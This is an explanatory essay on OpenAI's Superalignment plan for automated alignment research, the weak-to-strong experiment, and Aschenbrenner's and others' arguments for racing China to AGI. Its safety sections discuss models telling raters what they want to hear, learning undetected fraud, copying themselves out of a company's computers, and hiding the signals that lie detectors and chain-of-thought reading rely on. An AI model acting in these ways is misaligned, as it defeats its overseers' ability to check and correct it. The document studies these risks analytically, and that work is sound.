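# Automated alignment research and the case for racing to AGI

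## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research, 2022–2023

Automated alignment research is AI alignment research in which AI systems do a large and growing share of the work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly all the intellectual work a skilled person can, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. AI companies are trying to build both. "Superalignment" is researchers' term for aligning AI systems that are much more capable than the people who supervise them.

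Since 2024, some writers have also used the idea to argue that a country or company should reach AGI before its rivals. They accept the danger of hurrying because they expect alignment to be a solvable engineering problem, and expect AI systems to do much of the work during the race. The best-known version of this idea began as a research plan at OpenAI.

### Human feedback and its limit

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The result can continue a passage fluently but does not readily follow instructions. In the early 2020s developers closed that gap mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, break into a few steps:

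1. The model writes several responses to the same query, and people mark which response they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
3. Developers then adjust the first model by trial and error, so that responses with a high score from the reward model become more likely.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to those of a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power ("compute") used to pretrain GPT-3.

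This whole procedure depends on the raters' judgments in the first step. If they overlook an error, training doesn't discourage it, and if they like a wrong answer, training makes such answers more common. This does limited damage with short, everyday requests. But Burns and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that writes a million lines of intricate code. Nobody can read it all and say whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI called this a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF and warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

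### OpenAI's plans

In their August 2022 plan, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed to build on RLHF in stages. They would continue training models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models (an approach now known as scalable oversight), and eventually train models to do alignment research.

OpenAI already had some results for the second stage. It had trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI hoped to repeat this on increasingly difficult tasks, an approach called recursive reward modeling. The idea was that a person with an AI assistant could judge harder work than a person alone, so the pair could supervise the training of a more capable system, which could then help people judge even harder work.

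In describing the third stage, OpenAI admitted that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. It therefore chose "a more pragmatic approach", which was to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Over time, human researchers would do less of the research themselves and spend more time reviewing the AI systems' work. OpenAI thought it could probably build such a system without any fundamentally new ideas about alignment.

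They also listed ways the plan could go wrong. One fundamental problem was that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it properly first. In that case, they wrote, "we won't get much help from our own systems".

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that existing alignment techniques would not scale to it. A new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would try to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company could then run vast numbers of copies of it.

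To align this first researcher, the team would develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge. It would then check the trained model with automated searches for bad behavior and suspicious patterns in the model's internal workings. Lastly, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI would consider the effort successful only if the solution came with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

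### Why a trustworthy researcher looked like the easier target

Leike's optimism depended on pursuing what he called "a more modest goal" than solving every alignment problem. In December 2022, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* described this goal as aligning one system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than his team could. He explained his reasoning in July 2023 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Filan (2023). A superintelligence would be able to do almost anything, so its developers would have to align it across almost everything, and with much more certainty than tests can give. An automated researcher would have the narrower job of working out how to align a somewhat better version of itself. That version would do the same for the next, and so on until they reached superintelligence.

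Much of the argument depends on the claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it. Readers can often recognize a good paper that they could not have written. Leike also thought that the work would divide into small pieces, such as reading a finished paper and proposing the next experiment. People could rate each piece as it was completed, so nobody would need to train the system to pursue goals over months or years. This might make the system less capable than it could have been, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot can't accept much of this loss, but Leike thought his team could, because its automated researcher "doesn't have to compete in the market".

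Another reason for the plan was scale. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people must still do 1% of the work, each of them can get through at most about a hundred times as much. Adding automated researchers would require only more chips. Scale mattered to Leike because he considered a very fast rise in AI capability "reasonably likely", and he thought automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work each week would be a good way for alignment to keep up.

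Daniel Filan, the interviewer, said that a useful automated researcher would need to be clever, creative, able to plan, and unusually good at thinking about misalignment, which sounds like a dangerous system. He also asked what would remain for it to solve if people had already managed to align it. The newsletter post *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* argued more bluntly in 2023 that a human-level automated alignment researcher is already an AGI. Leike replied to Filan that the order in which skills appear is an empirical matter. Developers could measure how good a model was at lying, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped with research. That is a reasonable way to find out the order, but it gives no reason to expect the useful skills to appear first.

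Filan also asked whether people might accidentally train an AI critic whose comments merely sound good, then use it to train a second critic with the same fault. Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and proposed a measurement. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and separately ask the model to write a critique. If the model can pick out the flawed version but its critiques seldom mention the flaw, it has information that its human supervisors are not getting. Filan doubted that this fully solved the problem, since the model might learn to detect whatever looks like a flaw to people.

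Leike also told Filan that automation could help alignment research more than capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more). He accepted that a model good enough to do alignment research would also be good enough to do capabilities research. But far more people already worked on capabilities, he said, so if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This holds if each field receives a similar number of AI workers. If each receives them in proportion to its budget, the ratio between the two fields does not change.

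Even so, he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

The plan did not call for a race, national or otherwise. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that alignment might prove so difficult that all of humanity would have to work on it together, and promised to share its alignment research openly, when safe, so that every AGI developer could use it. In 2023 it said that helping to align other companies' models was an important part of the team's work, and that managing the risks would also require new governance institutions. The plan did assume rapid progress in capabilities. Leike said that plenty of people were working on making models smart enough and that they would certainly succeed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, linked the plan to a race in June 2024.

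### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the team published its main experimental result. Superalignment was hard to study because no AI was yet much smarter than the people supervising it. Burns and colleagues, including Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever, therefore used a small AI model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one to stand in for the superintelligence.

For each task they trained three models. The first was a small model trained on correct answers, the "weak supervisor". They then had it answer a fresh set of questions, and trained a large model on those answers, mistakes included. Finally they trained the large model on correct answers, to learn how well it could do at its best (the "strong ceiling"). The question is where the second model lands between the other two. If it only copies its supervisor, it scores no better than the supervisor. If the flawed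 answers are enough to point it toward the task, it may draw on abilities from its own pretraining and do better. The authors call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-supervised score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, on recognizing objects in photographs, the weak supervisor was an old image classifier called AlexNet, which identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A stronger model trained on AlexNet's answers reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct answers reached 74.9%. The stronger model therefore gained 7.6 points over AlexNet out of a possible 18.3, so the PGR is about 0.415,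 or 41.5%.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Large models nearly always beat their supervisors, though by very different margins:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak answers | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
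| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% at some small gaps | Going up in several small steps, each model training the next |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% | Extra pretraining-style practice on the same conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

The last row matters most for the plan. Weak supervision recovered least on predicting human preferences, which is the job of the reward model, the part of RLHF that would have to keep working as models became more capable than their supervisors. The authors concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They were still encouraged, because simple changes had helped so much on other tasks, though no single change worked on every task.

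The team acknowledged that the real problem might be harder. The large models in their experiments had little practice at imitating small models, and the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. A superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at imitating people, and might give the answers a person would give. To see how much this mattered, the team ran a version in which the question included the supervisor's answer, so that copying took no effort. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to about 0.002, and with the confidence reward it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05. The large models had also read plenty of human-level work on similar tasks during pretraining, but no comparable body of superhuman work exists for a future model to read.

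In an appendix, Burns and colleagues presented the method they tested as one candidate for aligning the first automated researcher under the 2023 plan. That route assumes that pretrained models are not already deceptive, that moderately superhuman systems are enough to solve the rest of the problem, and that those systems will be around for long enough to do it before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Burns and colleagues said they did not think these assumptions were necessarily valid by default.

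*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the method's main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. A strong model trained too long on weak answers learns to repeat their mistakes. In 2026, researchers also used the problem to test automated research by having AI agents try to improve these training methods.

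### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. The company disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other work. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset each quarter, was far smaller, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant an even share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. *Sam Altman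 and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the actual share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware, but that account is second-hand and deserves less weight than Kahn's reporting.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, did reply to Leike publicly, thanking him and describing an approach to safety that put more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

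According to Kahn, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so OpenAI never tried the plan at the scale it had announced. The shortage is therefore little evidence about whether the plan could have worked. It is more relevant to Leike's argument from scale. He had said that recruiting AI researchers would only be a matter of buying more chips, but the chips belonged to OpenAI, which had other uses for them.

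In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who were primary authors on the weak-to-strong paper, among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, along with Schulman and Wu. None of the three people who wrote the August 2022 plan still worked at OpenAI two years later.

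## How Situational Awareness joined the plan to a race, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024) on June 4, 2024, the month after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. He dedicated it to Sutskever and thanked Leike and Burns for discussions that shaped it. By the time Axios summarized it in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial stake in the subject.

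The essay predicts that AI systems could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027 and superintelligence will follow by the end of the decade. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that these dates rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The case for racing depends less on the dates than on how fast AI would improve after AGI, because that speed determines how much a lead of a few months matters.

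Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve very fast. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates how many automated researchers a leading developer could run in 2027. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of about 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would leave 100 million automated researchers working day and night, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading company in 2024.

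He doesn't expect this to make research a million times faster, since all those researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He considers a tenfold speedup conservative. By his estimate, people had been making AI algorithms about three times more efficient each year, or 100,000 times more efficient over a decade. Automated researchers might achieve that in a year or less, and he compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Researchers call a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems doing AI research an intelligence explosion.

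### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner builds his case for racing on this forecast, over several chapters. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.
2. China has a realistic chance of competing for it.
3. A treaty to stop or slow down would not hold, because each side could gain too much by breaking it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, but the problem is solvable.
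5. The United States and its allies should therefore get there first, with enough of a lead to spend part of it on safety.

*Situational Awareness* supports the military claim with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years in AI, or perhaps only months if the intelligence explosion is fast, could therefore become a lead in weapons comparable to the coalition's. He thinks it could even allow a country to find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines before they could fire.

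In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up. It could already make adequate chips, and in the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought it could also steal American algorithms and models. *Situational Awareness* estimates that American companies' secret improvements to algorithms could soon be worth as much as a cluster with 10 to 100 times more chips. Many of these secrets could be explained in an hour-long call, and thousands of people had access to them. Aschenbrenner worried even more about the theft of an automated researcher's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. With that file China could start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind.

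Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party to build what the treaty forbids, would be too easy. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and could still have retaliated if the other cheated. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild a few bombs would have had the other at its mercy. He thinks an agreement on AI would be as unstable as total nuclear disarmament, since a few months of secret work could bring a permanent advantage.

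The comparison is reasonable if the work can stay secret, but his own figures make that less certain. He expects the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and a country would struggle to hide a cluster that large. It might still divert data centers it had built openly for other purposes to the secret work. A treaty's stability therefore depends partly on what inspectors could detect, which he doesn't discuss when he dismisses treaties.

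He does want an agreement eventually. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China and other countries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs.

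Until then he opposes stopping. He says he had argued strongly against an AI pause, and in *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he writes that because America must lead, "we can't simply 'pause'". He still thinks AI progress carries serious danger. He calls the risks "manageable", but only if the people managing them take them far more seriously than anyone had so far.

### Aligning the first automated researchers

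Aschenbrenner's plan for managing the risk of misalignment comes largely from his old team at OpenAI, but he changes its target. The team wanted a "roughly human-level" alignment researcher. He doubts that the first useful one will be that close to human level, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. By the time a system matches people at its weakest research skills, such as planning or coordinating with others, it will be far better than they are at coding and mathematics.

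Developers will therefore have to align what *Situational Awareness* calls "somewhat-superhuman" systems before automated alignment research can begin. The chapter *Superalignment* compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and aligning true superintelligence to a first grader doing so.

At this stage he mainly wants systems to obey basic constraints, such as telling the truth and following the law. In his example, a company trains a model by trial and error to run a business and rewards it for making money. If fraud is profitable and nobody notices it, the training makes fraud more likely. RLHF can discourage fraud only if the human raters can recognize it.

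He proposes several lines of research, which he calls bets, for keeping such constraints in place when they can't.

Like Leike, Aschenbrenner expects developers to get some help without any new method, because judging work is easier than producing it. He adds that fraud may take longer to catch. Teams of experts could spend a lot of time on each example and reject most bad behavior, even from a system somewhat smarter than they are. This advantage shrinks as the gap in intelligence grows, and GPT-2 could not have reliably caught a malicious GPT-4.

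Aschenbrenner expects scalable oversight to help experts a lot when there is too much work for them to check. He is less hopeful about work that people couldn't understand at all. For example, an AI assistant's comments may be of little use to someone who knows only Newtonian physics and has to judge a model that has just invented quantum mechanics.

For those cases he proposes relying on generalization. Developers would train a model to be honest on questions that people can check and hope it stays honest on questions they can't. He is optimistic for two reasons. Models that learn good behavior from English examples tend to behave well in French too, without further training. And a model that is breaking the law probably already has the concept of lawbreaking, so its supervisors may only need to point to that concept rather than teach it.

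He admits he may be biased because he helped write the weak-to-strong paper. He says the paper's methods closed some of the gap between supervisor and model but "certainly not all". The results were weakest on predicting human preferences, the task that mattered most for alignment. He also warns against assuming that what holds for current models will hold for vastly superhuman ones.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle show whether a model is deceiving its developers. Aschenbrenner distinguishes three ways to attempt it:

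- **Reverse-engineering the whole network.** This would give the most complete picture, but he fears it may be as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain. Researchers would also have trouble knowing what they had found. Several internal features might look like the model's record of the truth, and one of them might really be its record of what human raters want to hear.
- **Looking for a particular signal, such as the activity that accompanies lying.** He is increasingly optimistic about building an "AI lie detector" this way, without needing to understand the rest of the network. He still worries that most of these techniques need a supervisor who already knows the right answers, or else need the model to generalize well.
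- **Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.** He thinks the first AGIs may well reason in readable English, which would make serious misbehavior relatively easy to spot. But further training could turn the text into gibberish, and models sometimes write an explanation that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

Some early readers expected the lie detector to stop working before long. A model that understood people well enough could predict that they would look for such a signal and learn to hide it. Aschenbrenner says developers should avoid training models against their own interpretability tools, because that would reward hiding the signal. This makes training less likely to teach a model to hide it, but would not stop a model that had worked out for itself that people would look.

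The last bet is testing, in which researchers would deliberately plant misaligned behavior in models and check whether safety training removed it. Early results were discouraging because some planted behavior survived. Aschenbrenner also wants reliable ways to measure a model's honesty and detect whether it has developed long-term goals of its own, and says the science of measuring alignment "is still in its infancy".

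Aschenbrenner thinks there is "a pretty reasonable shot" that all this will mostly work for somewhat-superhuman systems. But the bets could fail together, because trial-and-error training over long tasks makes a model more likely to learn harmful goals and may also make its written reasoning harder to read. He recommends avoiding this kind of training for as long as possible. Yet he expects AGI to come from agents trained by reinforcement learning, so a company that followed his advice might fall behind one that didn't.

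### Handing alignment to the automated researchers

Aschenbrenner doesn't think people can align vastly superhuman systems directly, so in the second stage they hand the work to somewhat-superhuman systems. If these systems prove trustworthy, developers run millions of copies as alignment researchers, alongside the copies that are making AI more capable. Each generation then aligns the next, as in Leike's version of the plan, but in Aschenbrenner's version this happens during an intelligence explosion and might have to be finished in under a year.

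The automated researchers couldn't rely on the first-stage methods alone, because the systems they had to align would have changed too much. Aschenbrenner expects new architectures and training algorithms, perhaps with worse safety properties. He is nearly certain that superintelligence won't reason in written English, since there must be more efficient ways for a machine to think. Developers would then be unable to read a model's reasoning just as mistakes became most dangerous, and would have to rely on whatever substitute their automated researchers had invented.

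He therefore sets demanding conditions for the handover. Developers need measurements of alignment that they can trust to know whether it is safe to continue. They need very high confidence in their methods before each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts both additional chips and more efficient algorithms. They should also be willing to devote a large fraction of their compute to alignment research, even though this leaves less for capabilities. He also wants further layers of defense, so that a failure of alignment need not become a catastrophe.

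No company was close to meeting these conditions. Aschenbrenner writes that none had shown much willingness to give up anything significant for safety. OpenAI had reportedly given his former team less compute than it promised.

The need for confidence before each order of magnitude would also be hard to meet during the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner predicts. Five orders of magnitude in a year leaves about ten weeks for each, including testing. *Situational Awareness* also notes, in its chapter on the intelligence explosion, that large training runs take months, so a company in a hurry would probably do only one or a few during the year. Each new model would then combine several orders of magnitude of improvements that researchers had discovered on smaller models. He calls this "kind of scary" because capability might rise in sudden jumps.

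It also means that for most of the steps, a company would have no full-size model to test. He says a company could give up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish its training runs in days, which would leave time for more of them. But then, in the middle of a race, it would have to accept weaker models than it could have built.

### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner wants to deal with the shortage of time by having a large lead and using some of it. He suggests that the leading country might need to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to be more sure its systems were safe, or to use much of its compute on alignment in the meantime. With a two-year lead, it could take those six months and still be well ahead, but with a two-month lead it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on as fast as it could.

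Aschenbrenner's main reply to anyone who thinks that racing and safety are opposites is that a country that hurries now can slow down later, when there are more capable systems to study and more automated researchers to study them. He also regards protecting AI companies from spies as a safety measure, because if China steals the model weights, the United States may no longer have enough of a lead to slow down.

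The extra time is useful only if someone can choose to use it. Suppose America is two years ahead of China but has three companies within a month of each other. A company that stops for six months falls behind the other two, however far behind China is. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner accepts that Western companies would have to coordinate before they could use their lead, and that commercial competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion instead.

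He expects the US government to solve this by taking charge of AGI development in 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint national project. He sees such a project as the only way to protect the secrets and maintain a sensible chain of command, but says he is "not confident" that the government would be competent.

Aschenbrenner also thought the United States was about to lose the lead he wanted it to use to make AI safe. In June 2024 he predicted that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved security. He therefore expected a tight race by default, with no time to get safety right. He called for a different race, in which the United States secured its models, brought its companies together and stayed about two years ahead.

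Some early readers thought his essay made this harder to achieve. He presents the government project as inevitable and says his main claim about it is descriptive. These readers replied that people who believe a race is coming will prepare for one, so the essay would help bring it about. Aschenbrenner himself expects dramatic advances in AI to alert the Chinese government as well as the American one. An enormous American project would presumably alert China too, so trying to extend the American lead might prompt China to start closing the gap.

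### Confidence, fear and the missing signal

In an earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner complained that the field was not on track, but he called alignment "a solvable problem" that machine-learning researchers could study scientifically as models improved. In 2024 he was still "incredibly bullish on the technical tractability" of superalignment, though he ended that chapter of *Situational Awareness* by warning, "We're counting way too much on luck here."

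He is confident about the research because he sees many promising ideas that hardly anyone has tried. But he fears carrying it out during an intelligence explosion, when tired people would have to make irreversible decisions within days on poor evidence. In a footnote he concedes that, given the stakes, muddling through is in some sense "a terrible plan", though possibly the only one available.

*Situational Awareness* also gives two reasons why automated alignment research might not keep up with automated capabilities research. Improvements in capabilities are easier to measure than improvements in alignment, so automated researchers may make faster progress on capabilities. International competition may also pressure developers to prioritize capabilities.

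He responds by calling for better measurements and more compute for alignment. Both would help, but nobody had the measurements yet, and the pressure he describes comes from the race. In a tight race, the people dividing the compute would have a strong reason to give alignment less. A comfortable lead would weaken that pressure, which is why so much of his plan depends on having one.

Early readers also objected that Aschenbrenner never says when safety should come before capability. He imagines the project's leaders learning that some alignment measurements look ambiguous and that the next generation might go wrong. They could delay the next training run by three months to find out more, but they then receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner asks what they should do but doesn't answer.

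His readers most need an answer in this situation, because two of his central claims conflict. If a lead of months could decide who dominates the world, giving up three months to gain more confidence is an enormous sacrifice. But if the next model might escape human control, not stopping could be far worse. To give a rule, he would have to say how bad the warning signs must be before the leaders stop, and whether they should still stop if China doesn't.

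He comes closest to giving one when he suggests "red lines", such as requiring that a model's reasoning remain readable, which developers could check fairly easily. He wants developers to set these limits in advance and drop them "only if absolutely necessary". But he expects superintelligence to reason in a form that people can't read, so he must expect developers to drop this limit at some point. He doesn't say what they should have in place before they do.

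Aschenbrenner might reply that nobody can write such a rule in advance. He compares the intelligence explosion to fighting a war, which depends on competent people making difficult choices with incomplete information. He may be right, but then his plan depends on the judgment of whoever is in charge, and he has little confidence in the companies and not much more in the government.

One early reader distinguished being ahead in AI from being the first to build superintelligence. The reader agreed that a democracy should take the lead and use increasingly capable systems to improve security and alignment research. But without more progress on alignment, the reader was close to indifferent about which country built superintelligence first, since a misaligned one would be dangerous wherever it came from.

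## How much the case for racing depends on solving alignment in time

In the nine months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a company chief executive, a congressional commission and several researchers gave their own advice on how the United States should compete with China for advanced AI. Those who favored a race mostly agreed about China, but some said far more about alignment than others. How much they needed to say about it depends on what they expected to happen if the United States didn't race. Someone who is sure that China will build superintelligence regardless may want to get there first even if alignment will probably fail, but there is less reason to take that risk if China might agree to stop.

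### What the proposals say about alignment

Aschenbrenner had the most to say, since his plan was to spend part of the American lead on alignment.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build up its AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

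Corr (2025) quotes this passage at length and endorses it in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. Amodei doesn't mention alignment in the passage. Corr recalls that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%, but he uses the figure mainly to show that Amodei is not a natural optimist. He praises Anthropic's guardrails and concludes that democracies must get ahead "and quickly", without saying how to align the vastly superhuman AI he hopes for.

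Amodei returned to the subject in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might then keep their lead for good because AI can help make better AI. He concluded that the United States should enforce its export controls on chips, and again said nothing about alignment.

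Amodei filled that gap a few days later in an interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk. If America and China were level, he said, America would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. With a two-year lead, America could perhaps spend six months, the same period Aschenbrenner had suggested, making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

Amodei also pointed out that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He preferred export controls because they widen the lead without using up that time, although he admitted that the approach "may be futile".

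In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a much blunter proposal. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The recommendation has no condition about alignment, perhaps because it concerns AGI rather than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain from AGI by using it throughout its economy, as countries did with earlier technologies, rather than by inventing it first. In that case, losing control might seem a remote danger, but there would also be less need for a Manhattan Project.

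In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Their refusal to sign is weak evidence of what either government thought about alignment, but Vance did not make his case for American leadership conditional on solving it.

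The same newsletter summarizes *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). The paper recommends deterrence instead of a race to superintelligence. It argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. The rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks, or to threaten to.

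Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike the racing proposals, their argument works whether alignment is easy or impossible. They still want the United States to compete in making chips and to adopt AI in its armed forces, but they think a bid to dominate through superintelligence would provoke an attack.

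Deterrence is also difficult, because each side must be able to see what the other is building and stop it without starting a wider war. The paper therefore calls for openness about AI infrastructure, clear rules for escalation, and data centers far from cities. A reader of the newsletter, citing the writer Robert Wright, observed that given the forecasts of the time, America's rivals should already have begun their sabotage, but apparently hadn't. They may have been counting on espionage instead, as the reader suggested, or may not have believed the forecasts.

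### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how much confidence in alignment a person needs before racing looks better than the alternatives. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence built in a race is aligned, whichever side builds it. The possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| One's own side builds aligned superintelligence first | 1 |
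| Both sides halt | 0.9 |
| A rival builds aligned superintelligence first | 0.3 |
| Anyone builds misaligned superintelligence first | 0 |

The halt is worth slightly less than winning because the world has to wait for the benefits of superintelligence. The rival's win is worth 0.3 because life under a hostile power would be bad, but not as bad as losing control to a machine.

Suppose a country has an 80% chance of winning if it races now. The expected value of racing is then 0.8 × *a* × 1 from winning plus 0.2 × *a* × 0.3 from losing, or 0.86*a* in total.

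The country could instead seek a halt, which succeeds with chance *h*. If the attempt fails, it has lost its head start and must race at even odds, which is worth 0.65*a*. Seeking a halt is therefore worth 0.9*h* + 0.65*a*(1 − *h*). The two options are equally good when

*a* = 0.9*h* ÷ (0.21 + 0.65*h*)

and racing is better when *a* is higher than that.

| Chance that a halt succeeds (*h*) | Racing is better only if *a* is above |
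|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (racing is better at any positive *a*) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 or more | Never |

If a halt is impossible, racing is the better choice however small the chance of solving alignment in time, because the alternative is to race later from a worse position. But the confidence in alignment needed to justify racing rises quickly as a halt becomes more likely, from zero when a halt has no chance to a third when it has a 10% chance. Two people can therefore agree about alignment and still disagree about racing because one thinks a treaty has a 1% chance and the other thinks 10%.

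If one country stops alone and its rival carries on, the outcome is worth only 0.3*a*, while racing is worth almost three times as much at every value of *a*. An advocate who compares racing only with stopping alone therefore needs almost no confidence that alignment will be solved in time. This comparison assumes that the rival would be just as likely to fail at alignment without competition. If the rival took its time and was certain to succeed, stopping alone would be worth 0.3, and racing would be better only if *a* were above 0.35.

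Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down by itself. That is a good argument against America stopping alone. To argue against seeking a joint halt, he also needs his claim that China is unlikely to agree to one. He called himself "relatively skeptical" of cooperation and guessed that treaties might make AI 10% safer.

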